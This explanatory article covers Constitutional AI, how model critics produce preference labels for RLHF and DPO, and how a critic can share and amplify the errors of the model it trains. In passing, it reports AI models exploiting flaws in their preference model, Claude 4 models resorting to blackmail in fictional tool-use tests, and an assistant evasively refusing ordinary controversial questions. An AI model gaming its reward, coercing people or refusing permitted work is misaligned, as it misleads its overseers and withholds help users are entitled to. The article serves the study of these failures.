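# Preference labels written by a constitutional critic, and the errors the critic shares with the model it trains

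## What preference labels do, and why a model might write them

Constitutional AI is a method for training language models in which a model, rather than a person, judges some of the training responses against a constitution, a set of principles written in ordinary language. The judgments become preference labels, which record that one response to a prompt is better than another. Developers mostly collected such labels from paid workers before the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in December 2022. Anthropic still trains its Claude models with techniques that grew out of it.

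The language model being trained is called the policy, and the model that assesses its responses is called the critic. The critic may be a copy of the policy or a closely related model, which is convenient but means the two may make the same mistakes. The harm a mistaken label does depends on how training uses it.

### From pairs to scores

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. In one response, the assistant agrees and recommends a fictional app called VeryEasyHack. In another, it strongly advises against hacking the network, saying that this invades the neighbor's privacy and could get the user into legal trouble. The prompt, the two responses and a label marking the second as better make up a preference pair. The label doesn't include the judge's reasons or show how much better the second response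 is, so a judge who finds it far better gives the same label as one who finds it slightly better.

Earlier that year, Bai, Jones and colleagues gathered labels of this kind from crowdworkers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The workers talked with a model and saw two possible responses at each turn. On the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest response. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, so the chosen response in that data is the one to avoid. The researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. A preference model trained mainly on one set of labels did much worse than chance on the other, but training on a mixture of both worked well.

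A preference model turns these comparisons into a score for any single response. The usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in full, rests on the Bradley-Terry formula. Let $r(x, y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

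where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters. If the wifi refusal scores 2.0 and the hacking advice 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives an 82% chance that a judge prefers the refusal. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing.

Training adjusts the scores until the labels in the dataset look as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the winning response and $y_l$ for the losing one, the quantity to minimize is

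$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

the average, over all pairs, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. In the wifi example a correct label costs the model about 0.2. If someone had labeled the pair the wrong way round, the cost would be about 1.7, and the pull on the scores would be four and a half times as strong. The loss has no way to tell a bad label from a surprising good one, so it corrects hardest toward whichever labels the preference model finds least likely.

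The preference model is usually a language model. Rafailov and colleagues describe how developers often build it by starting from the same fine-tuned model that will become the policy and adding one layer that outputs a single number. The preference model and the policy are therefore somewhat alike even when people write every label.

### From scores to behavior

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward responses that score well. Left alone, this process would chase high scores wherever they could be found, including in odd corners where the preference model is simply wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

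$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy of the model frozen before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the copy. $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind on which the preference model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

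The penalty does not fully prevent a policy from exploiting flaws in its preference model. In their RLHF experiments, Bai and colleagues split their labels in half, trained a separate preference model on each half, and then trained policies against one while scoring them with the other. The two preference models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one that supplied the reward gave higher average scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit quirks of the model it was trained against. This test catches errors peculiar to one half of the data, but it would miss an error that the labelers made consistently, because the error would appear in both halves and both preference models would reward it.

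Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate preference model or a reinforcement learning loop. It starts from a known fact about the objective above, which is that its best possible policy has the form

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it up or down according to the score, and rescale by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ is very expensive, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can also run backward and give the score in terms of the policy:

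$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is identical for both responses in a pair. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between scores, and the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that applies to the policy directly. Write $\rho_w$ for the winning response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and $\rho_l$ for the same ratio for the losing response. The loss is then

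$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big)\big].$$

Each update makes the winning response more likely and the losing one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the policy's implied scores still rank in the wrong order. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the wifi refusal and halved that of the hacking advice. The implied preference for the refusal is still only about 53%, so further updates on this pair continue to widen the gap. At the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical, every pair gets the same weight, whether its label is right or wrong.

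Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO with models of up to 6 billion parameters on sentiment control, summarization and short dialogues, and found it at least as effective as the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. But DPO depends on good labels about as much as RLHF does, because a systematic error in the labels reaches the policy either way, directly in DPO and through the preference model in RLHF.

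### When the responses change

Training changes the policy, and its new responses may differ from the ones in the dataset. This is an example of distribution shift, where the prompts or responses being judged differ from those developers used to train or check the preference model or the critic. Either one may judge the new responses unreliably, even if it was reliable on earlier ones.

One remedy is on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained. Basic DPO uses a fixed dataset. If the reference model wrote the responses, the data starts out on-policy and becomes less so with every update. If another model wrote them, the data is off-policy from the start, and Rafailov and colleagues reduce the mismatch by first training the reference model to imitate the winning responses.

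Roughly every week, Bai and colleagues retrained the preference model and the policy for their RLHF assistant, then used the new policy to collect more comparisons from crowdworkers. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models considerably higher, and the dataset gained more high-quality examples, which a weaker model could not have produced.

The prompts a model receives can also shift away from those it was trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios where they could use software tools. They concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. The great majority of the relevant training data was ordinary chat without tool use, which had been enough for models that people mostly used for chatting, but not once the models started acting on their own.

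### Why replace human labels

Collecting fresh labels from human workers every week is expensive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that in 2026 one piece of human preference data costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 300,000 human labels cost at least $300,000, and the same number of AI labels costs under $3,000.

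Human labels are also hard to inspect. RLHF typically uses at least tens of thousands of them, and they often stay private. Even when a developer publishes them, Bai and colleagues write in *Constitutional AI*, "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact" of so much information. Their earlier assistant, for example, often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers traced the habit to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. Evasiveness was an unwritten goal implicit in thousands of separate choices.

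This experience shaped Bai and colleagues' four motives for Constitutional AI. They wanted to study simple ways for AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, which they call scaling supervision. They wanted a harmless assistant that explains its objections instead of being evasive, so that making it harmless would reduce its helpfulness less. They wanted the principles behind the model's behavior to be visible in a list that a person can read in a few minutes. They also wanted to change the training objective without collecting new human labels each time.

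The experiment was deliberately extreme. About ten principles and a few worked examples for the critic replaced all the human harmlessness labels, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. They also point out that RLHF had already partly automated the feedback, since its reward comes from a preference model and not directly from a person. Using a critic is therefore a smaller step than it might seem, but it does remove people from the individual judgments, and the researchers acknowledge the danger that this further automates decisions and quite possibly obscures them.

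AI labels also have different errors from human ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data (labels from a model) has the reverse. Noise comes from workers' scattered mistakes and disagreements, and a preference model trained on many labels can average much of it out. Bias is a consistent lean in one direction. Collecting more labels from the same critic doesn't correct it, and because the labels are consistent, the bias can be mistaken for quality.

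The most troubling bias is one the critic shares with the policy. Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer because its training text often repeated a popular misconception, and the critic is a copy of the policy. The critic is likely to accept the wrong answer and may even mark down a correct one. Its label looks like any other in the dataset, so the preference model learns to score the misconception highly, and reinforcement learning makes the policy repeat it more often. Training a model on its own feedback can therefore amplify its original failings, in its values as well as its knowledge. A written critique may not expose the error, because the same flawed model writes it. Discarding low-confidence labels won't remove the error if the critic is confidently wrong.

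Bai and colleagues say that scaling supervision could work for very capable systems if the supervisor's abilities keep pace with those of the system it supervises, and if the supervisor stays aligned with its developers' intentions. A critic copied from the policy meets the first condition almost by definition. The second is harder to meet, because the copy probably shares any flaw in the policy's values.

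A model may still be able to usefully supervise related models. A similar concern is that models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output. Lambert argues that this has mostly happened only with unfiltered, repetitive data from a single model, and that mixing in human data and varied sources largely avoids it. His argument is more reassuring about synthetic data in general than about shared mistakes, because a quality filter can only remove the errors it detects.

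### Written principles in current training

Anthropic's first constitution for Claude was a list of standalone principles. In a May 2023 post, Anthropic presented it as a way to give a model explicit values, rather than values set implicitly by large-scale human feedback. Anthropic published a very different constitution in January 2026 and introduced it in the post *Claude's new constitution*. The new constitution mostly explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases.

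The post says that Claude uses the constitution "to construct many kinds of synthetic training data". It lists four kinds, all of which can be used to train future versions of Claude: data that helps Claude learn and understand the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with Claude's values, and "rankings of possible responses". A ranking is a compact set of preference labels, since an ordering of four responses contains six pairs. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, makes a similar point about constitutions in general in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026). Speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, he says that they can serve as instructions to a model but that their more important use is in creating and grading training data.

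Kutasov and colleagues built a dataset in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted a response to each, then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. Models trained on data made without the rewriting step misbehaved in 19% of test scenarios, about 19 times the rate of models trained on data made with it. Having a model review its own work against written principles can therefore be very effective. But in the same project, filtering a different dataset by preference-model score worked poorly. The researchers attribute this to the preference model being "similar to Claude itself" and poorly calibrated on what good behavior looked like in that setting.

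*Claude's Constitution* allows for this kind of failure. Askell and Carlsmith write in it that current models, including Claude, may have picked up mistaken beliefs or flawed values in training, possibly without being aware of it. They also expect to revise the document, parts of which may come to look badly wrong. Because the document relies on judgment, it leaves more for the critic to interpret than a one-line rule would, so the critic's errors matter more. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* similarly objects that so much of the text is deliberately hedged that a lot depends on the training process, and that Anthropic published too little about that process. The January post does not specify which Claude model ranks the responses, what share of the preference labels comes from those rankings, or how often a person checks them.

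## Producing labels from written principles

In the original 2022 experiment, Bai and colleagues used written principles to produce preference labels in two stages. First, a model criticized and rewrote harmful responses, and the rewritten versions became training examples. Then a model compared pairs of new responses, and its choices became the labels.

### Stage one: critique and revision

The process starts with an assistant trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. When a user asks for help hacking into someone else's wifi, it recommends VeryEasyHack. The same model then receives a prewritten instruction to identify ways in which its response is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". It writes a short critique saying that the hacking invades the other person's privacy and may be illegal. It then receives a second prewritten instruction,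 to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and replaces its advice with a refusal.

In this stage, a principle is a critique instruction paired with a rewrite instruction. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 of them. Many cover harm in general and differ mainly in wording, while others cover narrower matters such as gender bias, criminal activity or suitability for children. The revision has the same format as the original response, so the model can critique and rewrite it again under another randomly drawn principle. Each prompt went through four rounds. The model sometimes wrote a revision when it should have written a critique, so the researchers put worked examples before each request. In one of these, the critique finds nothing wrong with the response and the revision leaves it unchanged.

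Crowdworkers trying to provoke bad behavior wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a language model generated another 140,335. With four revisions each, these 182,831 prompts yielded about 731,000 revised responses. To preserve helpfulness, the researchers added two responses from the helpful assistant to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, on all of this material. The resulting model should refuse the wifi request in its first response, without needing a critique.

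This stage is mainly meant to give reinforcement learning a better starting point, so that the policy has less to discover by trial and error. Scores from a preference model trained on human labels suggested that the responses became more harmless but less helpful with each revision. Using more principles didn't noticeably improve the harmlessness scores, but the researchers expected a larger set to produce more varied responses, which would help reinforcement learning.

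Researchers still use this stage. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a version in which the critic returns a rationale and a short list of required changes, and the reviser must work only from that critique. This makes it easier to trace a change to its reason, but it also makes the revision more dependent on the critic, since the reviser isn't allowed to fix a problem that the critic missed.

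### Stage two: comparison

The fine-tuned model now writes two responses to each red-team prompt. Bai and colleagues don't carry the wifi example into this stage, but in response A the model might decline and suggest asking the neighbor for a guest password. In response B, it might decline and scold the user for thinking like a criminal.

A separate model, which the researchers call the feedback model, receives the conversation, one principle and both responses as a multiple-choice question ending with "The answer is:". This stage has its own set of 16 principles, and the researchers again draw one at random for each comparison. Under one of them, the feedback model should choose the less harmful response but avoid any that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". It should therefore choose response A.

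The feedback model doesn't have to write an explanation, or even an answer. The researchers read off the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to one. If it gives 0.42 to A and 0.18 to B, the label for A is

$$\frac{0.42}{0.42 + 0.18} = 0.7.$$

This is a soft label, which records the preference as a probability instead of a plain choice. One comparison per red-team prompt produced 182,831 harmlessness labels. The researchers mixed these with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels. They trained a preference model on the mixture and followed RLHF for the rest of the process.

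In the original Constitutional AI method, the critiques shape the fine-tuning data but don't produce the preference labels. The labels come from a later comparison, in which the feedback model's input includes neither the critiques nor the first drafts. The hacking advice and its revision would make an obvious preference pair, but Bai and colleagues never used them as one.

If the critic overlooks a flaw in stage one, the flaw stays in the examples that the policy learns to imitate. The comparison in stage two can catch the flaw only if one of the two responses is free of it and the feedback model recognizes the difference. If both responses contain the flaw, choosing either one doesn't penalize it.

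Smaller projects can run the same comparison with few resources. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied the method to Llama 3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with 6,000 AI-labeled pairs and DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The feedback model's output favored neither response in 3% of pairs, often because the responses were very similar, and the project dropped those pairs.

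### How closely the models were related

The 2022 experiment involved several models, but they came from one series that Anthropic had pretrained.

| Role | Model in 2022 | Relation to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the first responses | Helpful assistant | Close relative, with human feedback on helpfulness |
| Critic and reviser in stage one | The same helpful assistant | Close relative, and the source of the revisions the policy imitates |
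| Starting point for fine-tuning | Pretrained model | Direct ancestor |
| Writer of the response pairs | Fine-tuned model | The policy before reinforcement learning |
| Feedback model | Pretrained model, or the helpful assistant when it reasons in writing first | Same model series |
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned model | The policy itself |

Bai and colleagues call the feedback model "independent", and it is separate from the model being trained, but models from the same pretrained series can still share errors. The pretrained feedback model had at least never been trained on the critic's revisions, so it couldn't have picked up errors from them. This protection was weaker when the helpful assistant compared the responses, since it had also written the critiques.

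The researchers used the same fine-tuned model to write the response pairs and to start reinforcement learning because this limited distribution shift for the preference model, at least early on.

### The quality of the critiques

Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model (52 billion parameters) and found that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. In one sample, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the assistant gives practical tips. The first critique is correct that these tips could help someone commit a crime. By the second revision, the response describes stealing as "unethical and illegal" and suggests food banks, but the third critique is still that the assistant should have pointed out that theft is illegal.

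In the fourth round, the critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children. Nothing in the prompt suggests that the user is a child, but one of the 16 principles covers whether a response is appropriate for children, and the random draw seems to have selected it. The final revision no longer mentions the law.

Despite such mistakes, the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses, and the first revision usually removed most of the harm. The researchers therefore tested whether the critiques were necessary. Models of different sizes revised their responses either directly or after writing a critique, and a preference model trained on human harmlessness labels scored the results. Critiques improved the smaller models' scores but raised the larger models' scores only very slightly.

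Bai and colleagues kept the critiques anyway, partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. Their results weaken this argument. If a large model produces about equally good revisions with and without a critique, and often does so after an inaccurate one, the critique may not be why the response changed. Someone reading it for that explanation could easily be misled.

Some of the overstatement probably comes from the instructions, since several of the 2022 principles call for the strongest argument that a response is harmful or biased rather than a balanced assessment. But newer models can be too strict even when a task has clear rules. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts, using instructions that a program could check. Models from four families rejected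 about 15% of the corrections that the program had verified as good. An AI classifier attributed 38 of the 39 rejections to the model applying a stricter standard than the program, and one to a preference for the original draft. Some of the objections may have been right, since a checking program can miss things. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that models reject corrections mainly because they prefer their own work. It provides less evidence about subjective questions of harm, for which no such program exists.

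A critic may also apply the wrong standard. *Reflect* (2026) reports this problem in an adaptation of Self-Refine, in which a model gives itself feedback and then improves its answer. Although the model had a constitution, it sometimes based its feedback on values it had probably learned in earlier training, such as general helpfulness and harmlessness, and this hurt its performance on the constitution's principles. It performed well after the researchers rewrote the prompts to keep it closer to the constitution.

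### Turning critiques into labels

Later methods do use critiques to produce preference labels or scores. The three main ways of doing this depend on the quality of the critique to different degrees.

#### Pairing the revision with the original

The simplest approach treats the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. In the wifi example, the refusal is chosen over the hacking advice. A small replication, *contextual constitutional ai*, built DPO data this way from 3,000 red-team prompts. It took the idea from Hugging Face's guide *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*.

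With this approach, nobody has to compare the two responses. The label is correct only if the revision is an improvement, which is a fairly safe assumption when the draft is hacking advice but less safe when the draft was already good and the critic found a fault that wasn't there. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) adds a check by keeping only the revisions that beat the originals in a pairwise assessment of quality. The policy trains on those pairs with DPO, then writes new responses for the next round. The check should remove many failed revisions, but not those that the assessment wrongly rates as better than the originals.

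Pairs made by rewriting may also be too easy. For *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite rejected responses from Anthropic's harmlessness data under five of the 2022 principles. They then used a model to extract principles from the resulting pairs and predict the labels on unseen ones. Its accuracy was 92% to 94%, compared with about 61% on ordinary pairs from the same data. Even an irrelevant constitution, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs, produced 62.5% accuracy on the rewritten pairs, perhaps because the model avoided the harmful originals regardless of the principles. Training a preference model only on such easy pairs would give it little practice with close calls, such as the choice between two refusals.

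#### Reasoning before the verdict

A critic can also reason in writing about both responses before choosing one. Bai and colleagues tried this with the helpful assistant, using the prompt "Let's think step by step" and several handwritten examples. The critic usually picked a response in its reasoning, so the probabilities it then gave were close to 0 or 1. The researchers moved them closer to 0.5 before using them as labels.

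According to Lambert, having a model explain its reasoning before choosing is now more common than reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) uses a version of this for responses about images. After an initial judgment, the critic sees a correction proposed by another model, then writes a revised critique and names A or B. It doesn't see which response the other model preferred, and it is instructed to check the correction independently. It must choose a winner even if the responses are similar or both correct.

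Hiding the other model's verdict prevents the critic from copying it. The critic could still accept a mistaken correction that it found plausible and base its label on the mistake. A person can inspect the critic's written reasoning, but may also find it convincing if they share the misconception or don't know the subject.

#### Writing a critique before scoring

A preference model can write a critique of a single response and use it when scoring that response. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed such a system, Critic-RM, at Meta and described it in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*. It uses one language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write the critiques and produce the final score, with no stronger model as a teacher.

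To make the training data, the model writes ten critiques of each response in a labeled preference pair and gives each critique's verdict as a score from 1 to 10. A filter keeps the pair only if the average score for the preferred response is higher:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{w} \; > \; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{l},$$

where $s_i^w$ and $s_i^l$ are the scores for the winning and losing responses. Suppose the wifi refusal averages 8.2 and the hacking advice 3.1. If the existing label favors the refusal, the pair survives. Most of the labels came from public datasets of human preferences, although the researchers added synthetic pairs for mathematics and safety. In the mathematics pairs, the preferred response was the one with the correct solution.

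The model then improves the surviving critiques, either by summarizing several into one or by ranking them and keeping the best two. Training combines a loss for writing critiques, $\ell_c$, with a loss for scoring responses, $\ell_r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\ell_c + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_r.$$

The scoring loss is the usual one for preference models, except that the model receives each response together with its critique. The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first pass through the data and falls steadily to 0.1 during the second. Training therefore emphasizes writing critiques at first and scoring later, which reduces the risk of overfitting the preference labels.

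The two versions of Critic-RM reached 89.6% and 90.5% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of preference models. An ordinary preference model trained on the same pairs reached 86.4%. Accuracy rose most on safety questions, from 83.8% to about 94%, and fell slightly on easy chat comparisons. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised overall accuracy to 90.5% and 91.0%. These experiments used only one underlying model. Writing critiques also makes scoring slower.

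Yu and colleagues also tried training without the filter, and accuracy fell, particularly on the harder chat comparisons. This is good evidence that raw self-written critiques need some outside check. But the filter tests only whether the critic ranks the responses correctly, so a critique can pass even if its reasons are wrong.

The filter can also remove labels that would help correct shared errors. If people prefer a correct answer but the critic consistently scores a popular misconception higher, the filter discards the whole pair, including the human label that could have corrected the preference model. This keeps bad critiques out of training, but it also removes some of the best examples of what the critic gets wrong. Because the filter needs trustworthy labels, it can't screen out bad critiques of pairs that only a model has judged.

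### What the principles leave open

A written principle doesn't determine a label by itself. In the wifi comparison, the instruction to avoid preachy responses favors the suggestion about a guest password. A feedback model might choose the scolding under another 2022 principle, which is to pick the more ethical and moral response. Bai and colleagues drew one principle at a time, so they didn't have to decide which should take priority when principles conflict. The preference model learned from labels produced under different principles, and the researchers found that it behaved more robustly than when every label used the same one.

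The worked examples for written reasoning gave the principles even less influence. Each example had a slot for a randomly drawn principle, but its reasoning and verdict stayed the same whichever principle was drawn. In one, the critic compares two outlines for an essay on the fall of the Roman Empire and chooses the one that follows the formatting instructions, whether the principle concerns toxicity or family-friendliness. Such examples may have encouraged the critic to rely on its general sense of a good answer.

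*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for working backward from labels to principles, which is one way to study what principles contribute. A language model is given labeled pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. The method groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each principle predicts the labels. The most useful principles form a constitution, which a model then applies to new pairs.

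In one experiment, Findeis and colleagues reversed the human labels in a dataset, so that the less popular response counted as better, and extracted a constitution from the reversed labels. GPT-4o matched 66% of these labels with the constitution and 27% without one. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, did no better than chance with the same constitution. Written principles can therefore make a capable critic label against its usual preferences, but the same principles may have little effect on another model.

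The method can also expose habits that nobody intended to reward. In one dataset, a principle favoring numbered lists predicted 73% of the labels on the pairs where it applied. The method finds only correlations, so this doesn't prove that the annotators cared about lists. Different constitutions may also explain the same labels equally well.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the labels depend on which model and method apply the principles. The study used six language models and three datasets of human preferences. In one approach, a model read the entire constitution and chose a response. In the other, a model judged the pair separately under each principle, and the majority vote decided the label. The two approaches agreed on only 73% of pairs. Chance agreement would be 50%, so this is a little under halfway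 from chance to perfect agreement.

After the researchers removed weak principles and rewrote borderline ones using examples where those principles had failed, agreement between the two approaches rose to 78%. The majority vote predicted 64.6% of the human labels correctly, against 65.5% for the model's overall judgment. With the original principles, the gap had been almost four percentage points. Some of the overall judgment's earlier advantage apparently came from criteria that the constitution lacked.

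Clifford and colleagues also asked different models to apply the same principle. When both models in a pair considered the principle relevant, they favored the same response 72% of the time with the original principles and 73% with the improved ones. A single model agreed with itself across repeated runs about 81% of the time. This inconsistency could account for much of the disagreement between models, but the remaining gap of about eight points suggests that they also interpret the principles' wording differently. The weakest model agreed with the others only about two thirds of the time, while some pairs of stronger models agreed almost as often as a model agreed with itself.

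These figures come from everyday preference data, with extracted principles about matters such as detail and formatting, so they may not apply directly to a constitution that developers have written carefully for judging harm. The underlying problem still applies, because any list of principles leaves some conflicts and vague terms for the critic to resolve. Clifford and colleagues point out that a language model can resolve them using its own background preferences. If the policy comes from the same family, it probably shares many of those preferences, so the critic may prefer its responses for reasons that appear nowhere in the constitution.

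The researchers suggest looking for labels that change when a different model or method applies the principles, and having people inspect those cases more closely. This is a practical way to find ambiguous principles before training, but it won't flag a pair on which all the models make the same mistake, because their labels will agree.

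## Deciding which human labels to replace

A developer can use a critic for only some of the labels. In the 2022 experiment, Bai and colleagues had the critic supply every harmlessness label and people supply every helpfulness label. They could have mixed the two sources for both kinds of label, but they wanted to show that the method worked without human labels for harm.

### The evidence from 2022

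Bai and colleagues first tested whether language models could pick the better of two responses, using 438 comparisons they wrote and ranked themselves. Of these, 221 came from an earlier project, and models could already get well over 90% of them right. The 217 new ones were harder. Most concerned subtle harms, and in some the worse response was evasive.

Preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels scored both responses in each pair, while language models answered a multiple-choice question about the two responses. Larger language models did better, and they improved significantly when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Averaging over five samples of reasoning added a small gain. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size, the language models were becoming competitive with the preference models, and the trend suggested that even larger language models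 would match them.

The researchers used their own rankings as the correct answers. The preference models were trained on crowdworkers' labels, and the crowdworkers' standards differed from the researchers', particularly on evasive responses. Some of the models' measured errors may therefore reflect this difference in standards.

Crowdworkers then compared the trained policies. Each worker held an open-ended conversation, saw responses from two models at every turn and picked one. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots taken during training. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The policy trained on the critic's labels was significantly more harmless than the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness,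 with little loss of helpfulness. When the critic reasoned in writing, the resulting policy was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

### The fault in the human labels

Some of that lead probably comes from evasiveness that crowdworkers had rewarded in the human labels. Their original instructions covered only harm, and a canned response such as "I can't answer that" is harmless. For the new tests, the researchers told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Under these instructions, the harmlessness score of the policy trained on human labels fell late in training. The researchers suspect the policy was becoming more evasive, not more dangerous.

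Another measure supports this explanation. A separate model, trained to predict crowdworkers' ratings of harm from 0 to 4, scored the policies' responses to 64 hand-picked prompts. By this measure, the policies trained on human harmlessness labels and those trained on the critic's labels both became less harmful during training. Training on the human labels had reduced harm, as the researchers intended, but had also produced an unwanted habit.

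The 2022 comparison was not a fair one because the critic and the human labelers followed different instructions. Bai and colleagues wrote some of the critic's principles to discourage preachy or overreactive responses, but the human labels came from a period when workers had no comparable guidance. New human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed much of the gap. The experiment is stronger evidence that synthetic labels are easier to correct, since a developer who discovers a mistake in the instructions can rewrite a few sentences and relabel every pair.

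### Human and synthetic labels for the same task

The following year, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared human and model labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had a large model, PaLM 2 L, relabel pairs that people had already labeled, then trained one preference model on each set of labels. They used each preference model to train a much smaller policy, and human raters judged the results.

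| What the raters measured | Before reinforcement learning | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred over the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful responses preferred over the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant, and raters who compared the two policies directly had no clear preference. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model did, and raters tend to like longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the policies' win rates to 61% and 59%, still about equal.

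The preference models were less evenly matched. On summaries, the one trained on human labels predicted 79.3% of unseen human choices, against 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. On helpfulness, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. Yet the policies trained with human labels were no better than those trained with AI labels. Agreement with human labels is therefore a useful first check on a critic, but the quality of the trained policy is a more important test.

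Lee and colleagues also varied the size of the critic. On summaries, the largest agreed with human labels 78.0% of the time and the smallest 62.7%. The smallest often judged by position. In 56% of pairs, it chose the same position after the two summaries were swapped. To limit this, the researchers queried the critic in both orders and averaged the results. They tested the critic only on pairs where the human annotators were confident. Those pairs were probably easier, so the 78.0% figure is probably not directly comparable with the 73% to 77% rate at which people agreed with each other on this dataset.

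Even so, with the smallest critic, which was the same size as the policy, raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. In another experiment, the critic scored responses directly during training instead of writing labels. On helpful dialogue, this critic was the starting policy itself, and raters preferred the trained policy's responses 66% of the time. These results are good evidence that a critic needn't be stronger than the policy to improve it. They are weaker evidence about shared errors, because raters comparing the helpfulness of two responses might not notice a false claim that the critic and the policy both treat as true.

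*HRLAIF* (2024) found that after ordinary training on AI labels, a policy won more comparisons in human evaluations, but the share of its responses that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. The critic had judged some types of task less accurately, so the preference model trained on its labels was poor at recognizing correct answers. When the researchers made the labels more reliable for certain categories of prompt, satisfaction rose by 2.08% instead. A policy can evidently become more appealing while its answers get worse, and a test that records only which response people prefer may miss the decline.

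### Gains that come from a stronger critic

In 2023 and 2024, developers of many open models first fine-tuned them on responses from a stronger "teacher" model such as GPT-3.5, then trained them further on preference labels from GPT-4. The labels seemed to help a great deal. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether the improvement came from training on comparisons or just from replacing GPT-3.5 with a better model.

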